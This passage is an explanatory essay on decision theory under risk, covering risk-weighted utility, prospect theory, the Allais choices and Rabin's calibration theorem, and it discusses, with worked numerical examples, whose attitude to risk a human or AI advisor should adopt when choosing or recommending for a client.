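against −2 for Treatment 1. The two treatments are equally good when the chance of escaping the loss, squared, equals 16/18, which puts the threshold at 5.7%. Utility is still a straight line, so this patient can be cautious and value every year equally.

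With more than two outcomes, the formula climbs from the worst to the best and weights each step by r of the chance of getting at least that far:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(chance of x_i or better) × [u(x_i) − u(x_{i−1})]

with the sum running from the second-worst outcome to the best. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak applies it to someone deciding whether to leave a dull job, worth 4, for a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of turning out worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just enough to justify leaving. With r(p) = p² it is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, and the person should stay. With r(p) = √p, which favours the better outcomes, it is worth 4.88.

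An advisor can't tell from one answer which of these theories fits a client. The patient who would give up 3 years to avoid Treatment 2 could have the utility curve above, or linear utility and r(p) = p^1.73. To avoid a 50% chance of losing 4 years, the same patient would give up 2.3 years under the first description and 2.8 under the second. The advisor would have to ask about several gambles with different probabilities to tell which theory fits.

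### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. In its later version, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current position. The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

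The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, since a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent of 0.88 means that each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. People also replace a probability p with a decision weight

w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.17, and a 90% chance gets 0.77. For gambles with several gains or several losses, the theory ranks outcomes and weights cumulative probabilities, much as Buchak's does.

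The table gives the median sure amount that 25 graduate students treated as equal to each gamble. The students chose between gambles and sure sums of up to $400, and their choices show what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes.

| Gamble | 5% chance (average $5) | 95% chance (average $95) |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | $14: risk-seeking | $78: cautious |
| Losing $100 | $8: cautious | $84: risk-seeking |

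People who overweight small probabilities overpay for both lottery tickets and insurance. They underweight large probabilities, so they settle for less than the average payoff when a gain is likely and gamble when a loss is likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

Treatment 2 carries a small chance of a large loss, so the theory predicts caution. With the median numbers, Treatment 1 scores −4.1 and Treatment 2 scores −4.9, and the threshold is about 7.6%. Loss aversion plays no part here, because both treatments involve only losses and the factor of 2.25 cancels out. (The students were choosing about money, so applying their numbers to years of life is only an illustration.)

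If the chance of losing 18 years were 90% instead of 10%, the accounts would disagree much more. The middle columns show the sure loss, in years, that is as bad as the gamble.

| Account | 10% chance of losing 18 years | 90% chance of losing 18 years | Threshold for Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1.8 | 16.2 | 11.1% |
| Expected utility, power 1.285 | 3.0 | 16.6 | 5.9% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 3.4 | 17.8 | 5.7% |
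| Prospect theory, 1992 medians | 2.4 | 13.5 | 7.6% |

The first two cautious patients stay cautious at 90%. The prospect-theory patient becomes risk-seeking and would choose a gamble that loses 16.2 years on average over a sure loss of 14.

### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence against expected utility theory is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The options can be described using a draw from 100 numbered tickets, much as Ahmed does in a review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*.

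| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, because a 10% chance of winning is almost as good as an 11% chance and the prize is much bigger. Most also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 makes them millionaires for certain.

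No utility function allows both answers. Let the utility of $0 be 0. Preferring L1 to L2 means that

0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m)

Preferring L4 to L3 means that u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), which simplifies to

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m)

These contradict each other, however much or little the person values money.

A risk function can fit both answers because it can give the last percentage point before certainty more weight than a lower one. With r(p) = p², going from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the weight, while going from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021. With this function, both answers follow only if $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times as good as $1 million. That is plausible for most people, but it means that a cautious risk function alone doesn't explain the pattern.

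### Whether the common answers are mistakes

An advisor should help clients avoid the common answers if they are mistakes, but if they are reasonable, an advisor that corrects them is imposing its own attitude to risk. The popularity of these answers doesn't settle whether they are mistakes. Ahmed remarks that a mismatch between theory and practice may be irrelevant to a theory of how people ought to choose. The pattern also persists among experts. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers a similar pair of choices, with prizes of $25,000 and $75,000 that depended on the next day's Dow Jones index, and 53% broke the rule in the same way.

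The rule is the independence axiom. As Johan Gustafsson defines it in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, if someone prefers X to Y, they should also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z with the same chance of Z. In the table, Z is the prize on tickets 12–100, which is the same under L1 as under L2, and the same under L3 as under L4. Without that column, the two choices are identical. It is hard to see why a prize someone gets either way should affect what they want on the other tickets.

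Another argument for expected utility theory is that people who violate it can be exploited. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends each axiom by showing how someone who violates it can end up paying for nothing. In the simplest case, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade C for B, then B for A, then A for C, ending up with C again and less money.

The Allais preferences aren't circular, so the trap needs two stages. Suppose a woman has r(p) = p² and considers $5 million twice as good as $1 million. If she draws a ticket numbered 12 to 100, she will receive $1 million. Otherwise, she will choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she wants to choose the sure million, since that plan amounts to L4. But if she reaches that choice, the gamble will be worth (10/11)² × 2, or 1.65 times the sure million, so she will want to gamble.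 If she foresees this, she will pay in advance to have the gamble removed, even though sticking to her plan would get her the same result for free.

This kind of inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed worry about such theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Another worry is that they can lead people to turn down free information. A defender can say that the woman should keep to her plan, but then she must act against her own preference when the second choice arrives. In practice, a doctor who agrees a plan with a patient and then recalculates after each test result could, using this patient's risk function, end up recommending something the patient had wanted to rule out.

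Buchak replies that, beyond assigning probabilities and utilities, a person has to decide how much a chance of something better makes up for a risk of something worse. Taking the average is one answer, and she sees no reason to privilege it. In her view, each person may decide how to pursue their aims, just as they may decide what to value. The million on tickets 12–100 matters because it makes L4 a guarantee, which is a property of the whole gamble and not of any single ticket.

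Buchak does accept limits on reasonable risk aversion. She thinks that someone who never drives because of the risk of an accident, and misses many good things as a result, is unreasonable, even if perfectly consistent. She admits that the line is hard to draw.

Some theorists keep expected utility and redescribe the outcomes. They argue that ending up with nothing hurts more after a 99% chance of a fortune than after a 10% chance, so the $0 in L3 has a lower utility than the $0 in L1, and the contradiction disappears. But redescription could make any choice consistent with expected utility, in which case the theory would no longer rule anything out.

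*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites work by Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg that questions whether Buchak's theory accommodates the Allais choices. One difficulty is that "$1 million" isn't a final outcome. A new millionaire's life could still go well or badly, so even L4 is a gamble and lacks the certainty that was supposed to explain its appeal.

The independence axiom is very plausible when one looks at the tickets, and the two-stage case shows that giving it up can mean paying a small fee to protect a guarantee. But a sensible person might knowingly pay that fee, so it is hard to justify overruling a client who has seen the table, understands the conflict and still wants L1 and L4.

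### Describing a client and advising one

Prospect theory is less controversial because hardly anyone proposes it as a standard for how people should choose. The original 1979 paper, *Prospect Theory*, calls it a "useful framework for the descriptive analysis of choice under risk". Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise contrast it with expected utility and its risk-weighted extensions, whose aims are largely normative.

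The main reason is the reference point, which can move when only the wording changes. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. When the descriptions gave the number of people saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the descriptions gave the number of deaths, 78% chose the gamble, although the programmes were the same.

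The same thing can happen with the two treatments. If the patient thinks of years lost, the median numbers make Treatment 2 as bad as a sure loss of 2.4 years. If the doctor instead describes the worst case as the starting point and everything better as years gained, Treatment 2 becomes a 90% chance of gaining 18 years. The formula values that chance at a sure gain of 12.2 years, so the patient would give up 5.8 years to avoid the gamble. If Treatment 1 meant losing 4 years, the patient would refuse it under the first description and accept it under the second.

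An advisor that fitted prospect theory to a client's past choices might therefore predict the client's next choice very well but have no stable recommendation to make. If asked to match the client, it would first have to decide which parts of the client's behaviour to copy. After thinking it over, a client may well stand by a special concern for the worst outcome, but few would stand by a preference that depends on whether the doctor counts years lost or years gained. Loss aversion is harder to classify, because some losses do hurt more than equal gains please, but people sometimes regret letting the fear of a loss decide. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether an AI acting for someone should do what that person would do or what that person thinks they should do.

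### Why small bets are a poor guide to large ones

The easiest way to measure a client's caution is to ask about small bets, but expected utility theory gives absurd results for large bets when it is fitted to those answers. The economist Matthew Rabin proved this in 2000 and called the result a calibration theorem. ("Calibration" here has nothing to do with forecasts matching frequencies.) Buchak reports these examples, in which every bet is a coin flip and the person's utility curve never bends upwards.

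| Someone who always refuses to risk | Must also refuse to risk |
|---|---|
| losing $100 to gain $110, at any level of wealth | losing $1,000 to gain any amount |
| losing $1,000 to gain $1,050, at any level of wealth | losing $20,000 to gain any amount |
| losing $100 to gain $105, at any lifetime wealth below $350,000 | losing $4,000 to gain $635,670, with wealth of $340,000 |

Plenty of people would turn down the first small bet. Hardly anyone would refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin flip for a billion.

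The reason is that caution about small bets requires a utility curve that bends very quickly. If someone refuses to risk $100 to win $110 on a coin flip, the next $110 must be worth less to them than the last $100. A dollar at the top of that $210 range is then worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. If they would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the same drop occurs every $210. After $10,000, a dollar is worth only about 1% of what it was at the start, so even an unlimited gain adds a limited amount of utility. The exponential utility function that decision analysts often use would give the same absurd result if they fitted it to a $100 bet.

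The other two accounts can explain why someone would refuse a small 50-50 bet but accept a larger one if the possible gain is big enough. A person with r(p) = p² and linear utility refuses to risk $100 to gain $110, but will risk $1,000 if the possible gain exceeds $3,000. With the 1992 median parameters, prospect theory also predicts that people will refuse the small bet but accept the large one at a gain of about $2,740. Rabin suspected that loss aversion was part of the explanation.

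Changing theories doesn't guarantee a solution, however. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general non-expected utility theories. Buchak's formula also has trouble explaining why people refuse small bets in ordinary life. Most people already face bigger risks, such as to their job or house. Adding a $100 bet barely changes which outcomes are the worst, so a risk function with linear utility gives almost no reason to refuse it.

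Prospect theory's parameter estimates don't hold for much larger stakes either. Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from gambles of a few hundred dollars, where the value of money rises almost in proportion to the amount. Applied to Allais's gambles over millions, they make $5 million about four times as good as $1 million and predict that people will choose L3 over L4, but most people don't.

Hypothetical answers may mislead an advisor about how people behave as the stakes rise. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people were about equally cautious over small and large imaginary bets. When the researchers paid out real money, people were more cautious over the large bets. An advisor could therefore make a client far too timid about their life savings if it asked about $100 and scaled up the resulting utility curve, or too bold if it assumed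 the client's caution stayed the same as the stakes rose.

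## Whose risk attitude an advisor should adopt

An advisor that knows how cautious a client is must still decide whether to use that attitude in its recommendation. A doctor, for example, might be bolder than the patient and think the patient's caution misplaced, or might be more cautious and fear being responsible for a disaster. Most of the philosophical work concerns people who choose for someone else, such as a relative deciding for a patient, so its arguments need some adapting to apply to advice.

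### Three answers

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma assumes that the decision-maker knows the client's risk attitude, agrees with the client about the probabilities, and values the outcomes as the client does. The only open question is then which risk attitude to use, and Thoma sets out three answers:

- Permissive: the decision-maker may use any rationally permissible risk attitude, including their own.
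- Required: the decision-maker must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever the client's attitude is.
- Deferential: the decision-maker should use the client's own attitude.

The patient would give up 3 years of life to avoid Treatment 2, which carries a 10% chance of losing 18 years. Under the permissive answer, a doctor choosing for this patient could pick either treatment. A doctor who had to be risk-neutral would pick Treatment 2, and one who deferred to the patient's risk attitude would pick Treatment 1.

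Health economists often implicitly require risk-neutral decisions on behalf of all patients, however cautious those patients are. They measure health in quality-adjusted life-years, usually by asking questions that involve no risk, and then favour the option that produces the most of these years on average.

Whose risk attitude an advisor should adopt may also depend on whose decision it is. Thoma suggests that the duty to defer is stronger for someone who stands in for the client, perhaps with instructions, than for an official deciding which projects to fund. Advising clients about their own lives is much more like standing in for them than like setting public policy.

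### Interests, autonomy and responsibility

One argument for deference is that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in their interest. On this view, Treatment 1 really is better for the cautious patient and Treatment 2 for the risk-neutral one, even though both patients value years of life the same way. Anyone who wants to do what is best for a patient therefore needs to know how cautious that patient is.

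The other argument is that respecting a person's autonomy means choosing as they would choose. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, connects this with paternalism, which on one account means acting for someone's sake without treating their will as authoritative. Paternalists usually think they know better. A doctor who overrides a patient's caution while accepting that it is reasonable can't claim to know better, and Mogensen thinks this makes the override harder to justify.

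Professionals don't always have to defer to their clients. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that doctors need not order every test that a very cautious patient wants, and that a financial advisor cannot stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help. They use these examples to motivate the permissive answer, but the support is weak because declining to carry out a client's plan is different from carrying out another one in the client's name.

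The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that it is reasonable to choose more conservatively for other people than they would choose for themselves, even if their own choices would be fully informed and ideally rational. People feel responsible for what they do to others, and a decision-maker may legitimately refuse to let a terrible outcome happen "on my watch".

Thoma replies that if the decision-maker's distress matters, it belongs among the outcomes, and the choice is no longer purely on the client's behalf. Bovens must therefore mean that the decision-maker may choose the risk attitude, but Thoma finds it unclear why only extra caution should then be acceptable. Someone treating a desperate patient could say just as sincerely that they can't bear to deny the patient a last chance at a decent life.

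Neither intuition nor behaviour settles whose risk attitude an advisor should adopt. Buchak finds deference intuitive, but Bovens does not. A 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which Thoma cites, found that people's predictions of what others would choose were "relatively unrelated" to what they chose for them, so people don't seem to follow a strong norm of deference. They don't consistently lean towards caution or apply their own attitude either. Thoma remarks that only the permissive answer avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their obligations when they choose for others. This supports the permissive answer only slightly, because people may well be failing. Someone who takes a gamble for a friend after predicting that the friend would refuse it owes them an explanation.

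### Whether caution is an end or a means

Suppose the doctor gives Treatment 2 to a cautious patient who would have picked Treatment 1. The patient is lucky and loses no years. Has the patient lost anything else?

If a risk attitude is only a way of pursuing what one values, the answer is no, because the patient wanted years of life and got them. Buchak takes this view, on which utilities record everything a person ultimately wants and the risk function describes how they pursue it. Other theorists, including Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, think that people also care about chances for their own sake. In that case, the patient also wanted to be safe and for a time was not.

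Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the dispute with two travellers, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting in airports equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt arrives one hour early. On Buchak's view, they pursue the same ends with different strategies. But Pat seems to mind waiting less because it is safer, which suggests that safety is part of what Pat wants.

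Much of the case for deference depends on whether caution is an end or a means. If it is an end, ignoring it harms the client's interests just as ignoring their fear of surgery would. If it is a means, the doctor who picks Treatment 2 is still pursuing the patient's good in a reasonable way, and the argument from interests gives no reason to object.

The argument from autonomy might survive, but only if people's ways of pursuing their ends deserve respect as well as the ends themselves. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left-hand of two identical lettuces. Handing this shopper the right-hand one would not wrong them. Caution could be a similar habit, or it could be part of someone's character or a resolution about how to live. Even then, a cautious person might be glad to have someone more daring act for them.

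The same disagreement appears in medical ethics. *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, from Philosophy and Medicine, describes the philosopher Makins's argument that doctors should defer to patients' risk attitudes because these attitudes reflect what patients value or desire. To explain the opposing view, the article compares people who decide by gut instinct with people who reason their way to an answer, a difference that reveals little about what either group values.

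Thoma notes that a person's caution could be partly an end and partly a means, and that the two would be hard to tell apart in practice. An advisor can try to tell them apart by asking the client. A client who would resent having run the risk even if nothing went wrong is treating safety as an end. One who says "I'm a nervous person, so tell me what a calmer one would do" is asking the advisor not to defer to their caution.

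### When nobody knows the client's attitude

In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has hurt their shoulder. The injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you have to treat it without knowing how they feel about risk.

| Treatment | If it is a spasm | If it is a pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Relief | Intense pain |
| Ice | Moderate pain | Mild pain |

You could reasonably use either heat or ice on your own shoulder. For the acquaintance, Buchak thinks you should use ice, even if you would use heat on yourself, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Under her more general Risk Principle, you should use the other person's risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

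On this view, learning that most people would take a risk doesn't entitle you to take it for a stranger if a sizeable minority would refuse. A developer therefore couldn't justify a bold default by showing that most users are bold. This differs from matters of taste, where if you are buying ice cream for someone and don't know which flavour they like, learning that most people prefer chocolate could be a good reason to buy chocolate.

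Buchak's justification starts from the explanations a decision-maker might have to give. Whenever another choice would have turned out better, the person affected can ask why you didn't make it. Suppose you treat someone without knowing whether they have a pulled muscle or a spasm. If you use heat and it was a pulled muscle, "it might have been a spasm" will sound irresponsible to someone in intense pain. If you use ice and it was a spasm, you can reasonably answer that heat might have left them in agony. You owe a stronger justification to people who end up badly off, so bad outcomes should get extra weight, but not all the weight, because you also owe some justification to people who miss a large benefit. If the person was willing to take the gamble, "the risk was worth it to you" is a sufficient answer however things turn out.

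How cautious this makes the default depends on what counts as reasonable. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit. In her formula, that means r(0.5) = 1/6, so a person at the limit would refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip unless it could win them more than $500. If the risk function is a power of p, it is about

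r(p) = p^2.58

Treatment 2 is then as bad as a sure loss of 4.3 years, and the threshold for choosing Treatment 1 falls to about 4.5%.

That default leaves some patients worse off. When the alternative carries a 5% chance of losing 18 years, the rule selects Treatment 1 for a stranger. If the stranger is risk-neutral, they lose 2 years instead of an average of 0.9.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. An investor whose timid planner keeps them out of shares loses future income, which is worth having for the same reasons as the money they started with. Treating losses as much worse than missed gains already assumes considerable risk aversion, so the rule presupposes the caution it recommends.

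Buchak has since addressed this asymmetry. ANU School of Philosophy's *'Taking Risks for Others', a succesful Jack Smart Lecture* (2026) reports a talk in which she asked why it is impermissible to impose a risk on someone without consent when it may be permissible to deny them a chance of benefit. Her answer links choosing for another person with distributing benefits between people. In a conference abstract from the same month, Buchak (2026) uses this link to derive a general form of the rule, which applies whether or not the decision-maker knows the client's risk attitude.

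She had earlier suggested that a person's possible futures are like separate people, among whom the worst-off has the strongest claim. Thoma questioned why, if concern for a client's worst-off future self justifies caution, that concern should give way as soon as the client turns out to be bold. A natural reply is that people may sacrifice their own possible futures but not someone else's, which would make the client's consent the main justification for taking the risk.

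Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a gamble for another person even if it is worse on average than a safer option. The case is easiest to make when the person is vulnerable and all the options are bad. Suppose an unconscious patient can either have a short life in poor health, worth 1 on some scale, or undergo an operation with an 8% chance of a good life, worth 10, and a 92% chance of immediate death, worth 0. The operation is worth only 0.8 on average, so Buchak's default would rule it out. But it is the patient's only chance of a minimally decent life, and a decision-maker could reasonably give the family that explanation if it failed. Jonker, another philosopher, thinks instead that vulnerability makes caution more important. Hecht seems right about patients who have almost nothing left to lose, and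 Jonker about those who could still become much worse off.

### From one client to many

Buchak also applies her principle to groups. Nobody knows the risk attitudes of future people, so she concludes that decisions that mainly affect them, such as climate policy, should be very cautious. Richard Pettigrew argues that a similar principle, combined with the aim of maximizing total welfare, could favour human extinction over survival, because the future might go terribly wrong. He presents this as a reason to distrust such chains of argument.

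Mogensen doubts that respect for risk attitudes leads to either conclusion. The argument uses an example with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both give the common answers to the Allais choices, taking the sure $1 million in one and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other. Someone must choose between two plans for them, and a draw from 100 tickets decides the prizes.

| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
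|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 |
| F | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 |

Both of them prefer F, which gives Afryea the sure million and Beom-seok the 10% chance of $5 million. But whichever ticket is drawn, E and F pay out the same two prizes and differ at most in who gets which. Someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are has no reason to prefer F. So if choosing E is disrespectful, as Mogensen thinks, the reason must be what we owe to each person.

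That means working out how good each plan is for each person, by their own risk attitude, before combining the results. The calculation fails for people who would exist under some outcomes but not others, because they have no level of welfare in outcomes where they never exist. Decisions about the far future often involve many such people. The objection therefore limits where Buchak's principle applies, but it doesn't affect the rule for a client who is already alive.

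In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel identifies a problem even when everyone exists. Buchak derives a theory of fair distribution from what cautious people would choose if they didn't know which member of society they would be. The theory gives more weight to the worse off. Nebel considers two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states of the world. The numbers are levels of well-being.

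| Policy | State 1: Cat | State 1: Dan | State 2: Cat | State 2: Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 15 | 60 | 20 |

Suppose we give the worse state or worse-off person a weight of 0.75 and the better one a weight of 0.25. Policy D is then worth 30 to Cat and 16.25 to Dan, while policy C is worth 27.5 to Cat and 12.5 to Dan, so both prefer D. Each would prefer D on any plausible attitude to risk, because it gives each of them at least as good a chance as C of reaching any given level of well-being.

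If the same weights are applied to society as a whole, society should choose policy C, even though everyone prefers policy D. Policy C scores 20 in both states. Policy D scores 16.25 in state 1 and 30 in state 2, which gives an overall score of 19.7 when the worse state gets extra weight. An alternative is to score each person's gamble first and then combine the scores. This respects unanimous preferences, but it can select a policy that produces a worse distribution in every state. Nebel argues that Buchak's own method can both override unanimous preferences and select a policy that is worse in every state.

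The objection is to the step from individuals to society, so it matters to a developer choosing a default for millions of clients but not to a doctor with one patient. The developer has to consider it because caution about the total outcome across clients may not protect any particular client.

### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply Thoma's three answers to AI agents and describe two ways to design such agents. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is a good candidate for this design, because other people will take its actions as the user's own. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results. Its developer sets or limits its risk attitude, and users choose between tools much as they choose between investment funds.

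The broker Charles Schwab offers an example of such a menu. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 in its conservative model portfolio would have grown to $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14.0%. In the aggressive one it would have grown to $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Even an unsophisticated investor can understand that choice. The menu also excludes portfolios made up only of shares or only of bonds.

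Developers of AI tools could publish similar records. For travel assistants with different attitudes to risk, these might include the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Such records are harder to compile for a proxy that adapts to one user, so predicting its behaviour depends on how well users know themselves and how closely the proxy fits them.

Copying the user's risk attitude is also difficult, because a user's attitudes can conflict. Someone may be cautious about each investment and also about being poor in old age. An advisor that defers to the caution about each investment will recommend safe bonds every time and probably leave the client with much less at retirement.

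There are several compromises between full deference and a fixed attitude. One is deference with guardrails, in which the AI matches its user's risk attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer three reasons for guardrails. First, developers have a duty of care towards users, as food manufacturers do towards customers, and an assistant that matched an extremely bold investor might put everything into lottery tickets. Second, matching a user can endanger other people. A self-driving car whose owner can't stand being late might drive 30 mph over the limit because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. Third, developers share responsibility for what their systems do, so their own attitudes to risk deserve some weight. This third reason resembles Bovens's argument, with the developer in place of the worried decision-maker.

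The case for protecting other people is strong, but Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that the case for protecting users from themselves is more doubtful. They offer no general test for when a risk attitude becomes unreasonable. Developers have a real interest in avoiding blame, but that gives users no reason to accept worse advice.

### When the client can refuse

Most of these arguments are about someone who makes the choice. An advisor leaves the choice to the client, which affects some of the arguments more than others.

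The argument from interests applies just as strongly when the doctor only gives advice. A cautious patient who follows a recommendation to take Treatment 2 faces the same 10% chance as one whose doctor made the decision, so if the gamble was bad for the patient, the advice to take it was bad too.

The argument from autonomy is weaker for recommendations, because they override nobody. An advisor may argue for a different attitude, for example by telling a client that their caution will cost them a lot over thirty years. But it must not build that attitude into the recommendation without saying so, because the client would then not know what to refuse.

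Bovens's argument has little force when the client makes the decision. The disaster would then follow from the client's own choice, so the advisor has much less claim to a say in how much risk to run. An advisor who feels unable to recommend a gamble can say so and still describe the gamble accurately.

Buchak's rule also doesn't apply in most cases. It is for people who don't know the client's attitude to risk, but an advisor in conversation can ask the client with the painful shoulder whether they would risk intense pain for a chance of relief. The rule is still useful if the client can't answer or wants one quick recommendation. Even then, "use ice, unless you'd accept a risk of worse pain for a chance of relief" is better advice than "use ice".

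All this assumes that the client can refuse in practice. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 with a human supervisor at the wheel, who could in principle have intervened at any moment. The car's software first detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the impact but sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before. The supervisor had completed the route more than 70 times, and investigators called her distraction typical of "automation complacency".

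Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers might try to escape liability by asking users to approve a plan at the last second. They say approval is genuine only if users can see what the AI is doing and why, and have enough attention to take it in. Advice is rarely so rushed, but clients may also stop checking an advisor that has been right 70 times. When a client accepts recommendations automatically, the advisor is in effect choosing for them, and the arguments for deference apply in full again. Some professionals also have legal duties that a client's consent doesn't remove.

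### One model, many choices

A human doctor advises one patient at a time, but the developer of a widely used model in effect decides how it will respond to every patient with the same problem. Thoma calls the resulting difficulty the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent acts on behalf of some human, but it is often unclear whether that is the individual user or someone who controls many such agents, such as a designer or regulator. The two can reasonably want the agent to have different attitudes to risk.

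In Thoma's example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to Accident 2 would save 1.5 lives on average, but many people would choose Accident 1, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

Now suppose a designer must settle 100 such choices at once, with independent risks. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people, while always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average. The second policy saves fewer people than the first only if the team succeeds fewer than 34 times out of 100, which has about a 0.04% chance of happening. Caution that seemed sensible in each case would almost certainly save fewer people overall, so Thoma concludes that the system should be risk-neutral from the designer's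 point of view.

The conclusion depends heavily on independence. If every rescue relies on the same weather forecast or the same faulty map, they tend to succeed or fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of the n rescues, each with a probability p of success. The standard deviation of the number of successes is

√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

With n = 100 and p = 0.5, the average stays at 150 lives, but the spread grows quickly. The two middle rows use a normal approximation.

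| Correlation between rescues | Standard deviation, in lives | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 21 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 16% |
| 1 | 150 | 50% |

If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, the designer faces a single coin flip between saving 300 people and saving nobody. Repetition then removes none of the risk, so caution is as reasonable as it was in the single case.

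Clients of one AI model are likely to have correlated risks. If it recommends the same shares to a million people, a crash will hit them all in the same week. They also share its mistakes. Suppose the model tells 10,000 patients that Treatment 2 carries a 10% risk when the true figure is 15%. If they all take it, they will lose about 27,000 years of life between them, compared with 20,000 under Treatment 1. With so many patients, the loss is practically certain, because the same error affects them all and doesn't average out. A developer who is risk-neutral about independent outcomes therefore still has good reason to be cautious about relying on one model's probabilities.

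The rescue example is a poor guide to personal advice even if the risks are independent, because the designer's total combines the outcomes of different people. A cautious patient who takes Treatment 2 faces the same odds whether or not 9,999 others take it too, and gains nothing from their good luck. Thoma accepts that a cautious user would not endorse the switch to risk neutrality. If a recommendation affects only the client, a better total across all clients is no reason for that client to take a gamble they don't want.

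The situation is different when the same client faces many similar gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, which many people would refuse. Far more would accept 100 such flips, and with good reason, since the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. An advisor can point this out to a client who makes small investments every month, or to shareholders with stakes in many companies, without imposing anyone else's attitude to risk on them.

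For systems that act, Thoma finds drawbacks whether or not designers adopt the individual user's risk attitude. Adopting it respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and users often have to live with the memory of what their machine did. But it requires designers to ignore the foreseeable total effect of their own decision. Thoma doesn't think the right choice is obvious and suggests it may vary by context.

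The designer's view is most persuasive when the risks fall on third parties. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, but over 100,000 independent cases that policy would kill about 300 people, while changing lanes would kill about 200. The passenger's caution can't settle this choice, because the passenger is safe either way. The pedestrians and the people in the other cars never agreed to either gamble, and if they don't know in advance which position they will be in, they have good reason to want the car to change lanes.

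## How decision analysts measure and use a client's risk attitude

To follow a client's attitude to risk, an advisor first has to measure it. Decision analysts, who help companies, hospitals and governments with difficult choices, have done this since the 1960s. When the outcomes are sums of money, they usually express the client's caution as a single number, and they often find that a rough value is enough.

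### The steps of an analysis

Suppose a customer offers the owner of a small engineering firm a job with two payment options. A fixed fee would bring a sure profit of $12,000. A share of the customer's savings from the work would bring a profit of $40,000 if the work succeeds and a loss of $10,000 if it fails.

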